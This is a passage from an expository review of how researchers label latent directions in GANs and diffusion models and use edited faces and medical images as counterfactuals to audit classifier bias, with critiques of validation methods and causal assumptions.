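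Reviewer 1 also asked whether the meaning came from the principal components at all. Restricting an edit to a few layers may make almost any direction look cleaner, and the paper did not test random directions or coordinate axes with the same restriction. After reading the researchers' reply, Reviewer 1 still recommended rejection and wrote that they had ignored this question. Reviewer 4 was no longer convinced that the components were meaningful, but still leaned towards acceptance because of the layer-wise edits.

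These objections matter more when there are many candidates, such as the 3,420 edits from GANSpace's first 20 components. If a useless edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the label "glasses" in the few pictures someone inspects, about three will match it by chance.

A side effect can also go unnoticed when only a few pictures are checked. Suppose an edit adds a hat to one face in five. There is a 33 per cent chance that none of five randomly chosen faces will gain a hat, and an 11 per cent chance that none of ten will. If no hat appears in ten pictures, an observer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the edit adds one to less than about 26 per cent of faces. If none appears in 300 pictures, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. These figures assume that the observer notices every side effect, which is optimistic for changes subtler than a hat.

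In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) write that unsupervised methods for diffusion models still rely on manual inspection to give directions a meaning, which makes large studies impractical. They instead take the meaning from text prompts, by comparing the model's internal features for prompts such as "a doctor" and "a female doctor".

Defining a direction with a prompt removes the need to name it afterwards, but the prompt can still change other traits. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that age or style may change along with gender. They treat occasional changes as noise and consistent ones as learned associations. They also repeated their gender comparisons with different wording. Replacing "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" gave results that correlated at 0.92 with the originals, but using "Mr." and "Ms." gave a correlation of only 0.72.

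### Asking people who don't know the label

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, asked people to describe how directions changed the images before anyone had named the directions. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places and chose directions that changed a given layer's features as little as possible, to make each change small enough to describe.

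One study applied 20 directions to each of 64 random codes for each of four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). Online workers saw the image before and after a move of 6 units along the direction and described the main differences in their own words. This gave 5,120 descriptions.

In a separate comparison, Schwettmann and colleagues collected 6,000 descriptions for each of three sets of 600 directions. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning.

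| Directions | Agreement between descriptions | Distinct words used |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-selective | 0.393 | 3,156 |
| Random | 0.375 | 2,316 |
| GANSpace | 0.343 | 2,975 |

GANSpace's directions scored lower than the random ones. Without the random control, GANSpace's score of 0.343 might have looked like evidence that people agreed about what its directions did. But the comparison disadvantages GANSpace, because it used no layer-wise edits and probably included many minor components. The differences are also small, and the paper gives no margins of error. On a simpler measure, which counts shared words and phrases, the random directions ranked first and the layer-selective ones last.

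The layer-selective directions still changed several things at once, so Schwettmann and colleagues used the descriptions to compute a direction for each word. If D contains one annotated direction per row, and W has a 1 wherever a description uses a given word, the word directions are the rows of

E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD

This is ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, here with λ = 100. If no description used more than one word, each word's direction would be a scaled sum of the directions people described with it. When words occur together, the regression estimates the separate effect of each, but it can't separate two words that always occur together.

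To test whether the directions matched their labels, Schwettmann and colleagues showed people a word, a new starting image and four edited versions of that image, and asked which edit matched the word. One edit used the word's direction and the other three used directions for other words, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They tested each word with three sets of starting images and alternative directions, and five people judged each set.

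People chose correctly 66 per cent of the time on average, from 60 per cent for kitchens to 76 per cent for lakes. Among the most common words, they did best on attributes such as colours (79 per cent), worse on objects (64 per cent) and worst on geometry (47 per cent). They chose correctly every time for "brown" in kitchens, but in only 2 of 15 answers for "angle". Random guessing would give 2 or fewer correct answers about a quarter of the time, so the "angle" direction may have had no recognisable connection with its name.

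When Schwettmann and colleagues learned the directions from one kind of scene and tested them on another, people's accuracy in recognising the concept fell to 39 per cent. This is better than guessing, but it is not the majority of cases that the paper claims. Some of the failures are unsurprising, since adding kitchen appliances to a lake would require an image unlike anything in the training set.

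They also trained linear classifiers to tell a word's edits from other edits, with average accuracies of 73 to 80 per cent on held-out images. This is weaker evidence for the names than the human test, because a classifier can use any visible difference, as the reconstructor in Voynov and Babenko's method can. But the human test doesn't test selectivity. If a direction adds snow and removes all the trees, people will still choose it for "snow" if none of the other three edits adds snow.

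### Controlled faces with human labels

Balakrishnan and colleagues used human judgments both to find their directions and to check the edited images. They wanted to measure bias in gender classifiers, so an edit that changed an unintended attribute could lead to the wrong conclusion.

They generated 5,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and had five people rate each one for each of eight attributes: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. They fitted linear models to these ratings and made the direction for each attribute perpendicular to the boundary normals of the others. Before this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

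They then built 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set started from a code on the boundaries for skin colour, hair length and gender, and contained every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance. People also rated all 8,000 of these faces. The two rounds needed 520,000 ratings, which took about 10 hours. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings would have cost about $6,240.

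The second round checked whether each edit produced the attribute it was labeled with. In one example, the generator was meant to produce a woman but people saw a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the perceived gender as the correct answer, so a failed edit like this didn't count as a classifier error. They also removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and later those of children and teenagers, leaving 5,335 images.

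On real portraits of members of parliament, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all affected them. The results probably differ because hair length and skin colour are correlated in the real portraits, which include almost no light-skinned women with short hair. Errors due to short hair can therefore look like errors due to dark skin.

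This is good evidence about hair length, because the generated set contains plenty of faces in each combination. It is weaker evidence that a classifier treats racial groups equally, because the edit changes perceived skin colour but may leave other facial features unchanged, and the generator was trained mainly on white faces. The result also does not cover other tasks, such as face recognition. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) combined 10,200 synthetic faces with 555,000 human annotations and found that three face-recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

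### An edited image as evidence of what would have been

Researchers who use edits to test a classifier want to know what it would have decided if only one attribute had been different. The argument from an edited image to such a conclusion has four premises:

1. The edit changes the intended attribute, as people perceive it.
2. The edit changes nothing else that affects the classifier's decision.
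3. The edited image is realistic enough that the classifier isn't reacting to visible or hidden defects.
4. The classifier itself stays the same, so any change in its decision comes from the image.

If all four premises are true, the difference between the two decisions is the attribute's effect on that classifier for that image. Averaging this difference over many starting codes gives the average effect. The fourth premise is easy to satisfy, and human ratings can test the first. Raters can also screen out obvious fakes, but they may miss defects that affect a classifier.

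Entanglement may make the second premise false. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening the hair in an image of a man often added a beard, even after they made the directions perpendicular. If the classifier then changes its decision, either the hair or the beard could have caused the change.

They reply that an edit doesn't have to be perfectly selective if people measure its side effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long hair raises the error rate for men by 4 percentage points, a beard lowers it by 8, and the hair edit adds a beard to half the men. The average effect of the edit is then 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0, so hair length appears to have no effect. But the error rate rises by 4 points among men who gained no beard and falls by 4 among those who did. A regression that includes both attributes can recover the separate effects of hair length (+4) and beards (−8).

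Something similar may have happened in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, where hair length made little difference to errors on men. They suggest that the added beards are a likely reason.

The correction works only under three conditions, all stated in the paper. The model must fit the relationship between attributes and errors reasonably well, and it must include every relevant attribute that changes with the edit. It must also leave out attributes that the intended attribute influences, because including them would remove part of the effect under study.

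The first condition fails if attributes interact. In the experiment, the effect of gender on errors was fairly steady among adults but different for children, so the main analysis covered only adults. The correction also requires the attributes to vary somewhat independently. If the hair edit gave every man a beard, no regression on those images could separate the effect of hair from the effect of beards.

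The second condition can't be verified completely. After collecting all the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that changing dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women tended to add earrings. A gender classifier could use earrings as a cue and do unusually well on these women, but the regression couldn't correct for earrings because nobody had rated them. A new round of ratings would allow that correction, but not corrections for side effects that nobody has noticed.

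The third condition depends partly on what we mean by the attribute. Beards and earrings should change with the edit if we count them as part of a gendered appearance, but we should correct for them if we want to study facial shape alone. These are different questions about the classifier, and neither the generator nor the regression determines which one to ask. Denton and colleagues avoided the problem by not editing gender. They objected that such an edit would only change a set of stereotyped features, and that presenting it as a change of gender could reinforce the stereotypes.

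Even after a perfect correction, an edit can show only how the classifier responds, because the researcher changes only the classifier's input. If an edit makes a face older and its hair grey, the image doesn't show what that person will look like in 30 years, or that ageing caused the grey hair. Denton and colleagues warn that the latent space contains no model of cause and effect, only relationships between features in the training images.

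Whether a bias appears can also depend on how the images are edited. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested a classifier that predicts how attractive a face looks. Its main method for generating counterfactual images revealed a bias related to skin colour, while simpler baseline transformations showed almost none. A finding of no bias may therefore mean only that the edits didn't change the right features.

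### Recent audits and medical images

More recent audits still change one attribute at a time, but some use other editing tools instead of latent directions. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) used StyleGAN3 to generate base faces and selected demographic groups by clustering its latent codes. A diffusion model then changed pose, lighting or expression directly in the image. The resulting 10,000 faces cover 200 identities in each of five groups, with ten versions of each identity.

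Their validation provides less support than it seems to. They present a detector's 98.2 per cent accuracy as evidence of realism, but the detector was telling real faces from synthetic ones, so high accuracy suggests that a network can easily recognise the faces as synthetic. They also report 89 per cent agreement between people who checked the realism and the edits, but raters could agree that an edit had failed.

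A better check is Reaj and colleagues' comparison with three datasets of real faces, where differences between groups followed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. However, they report that the gap between the best and worst group fell from 6.3 percentage points with one recognition model to 2.5 with another, which doesn't match the gaps of 4.4 and 1.3 calculated from their accuracy figures for each group.

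*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits the apparent race and gender of people in real photographs. To check that the edits stayed on the face, it compares pixels inside and outside the face region in 480 pairs of images. The average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside. The same test would work for GAN directions, where it would detect the microphone and the open road but not a change within the face, such as an older appearance.

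The study also used GPT-4o to identify race and gender in a subset of the images. Its answers matched the intended labels 97.9 per cent of the time for race and 100 per cent for gender. But GPT-4o also interprets images and text, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the kind of model under study. Human raters would have been a more independent check.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* reports no known earlier work on whether edits such as adding a hat or changing hair colour succeed equally well across demographic groups. If an edit works less well on one group, a classifier may seem less sensitive to the attribute in that group only because the attribute changed less. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, found too few experiments comparing synthetic benchmarks with real data. It recommends repeating each evaluation on different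 parts of a dataset and reporting how much the results vary.

In medicine, an edited image could show a doctor which visible feature led to a prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a 2026 review, describes a model that learns separate latent dimensions for visible traits of embryos. Editing one dimension shows how the model's score would change if that trait improved or worsened while the others stayed the same. As with faces, this argument depends heavily on the other traits really staying the same, which an embryologist would have to confirm.

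Other medical studies use a GAN's latent space without editing images. *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* describes one that used StyleGAN's W space to group tissue images by how their cells look. A wrong label in such a study would put images in a misleading group, but nobody would present a generated image as evidence about a patient.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate retinal images showing how a healthy eye might have looked with a disease. It defines a counterfactual as a small, realistic and meaningful change that makes a trained network alter its diagnosis. Because the diagnosis changes by definition, the new diagnosis isn't evidence that the change looks like the disease. Independent evidence could come from eye doctors who don't know which images have been edited, or from a network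 trained on other patients.
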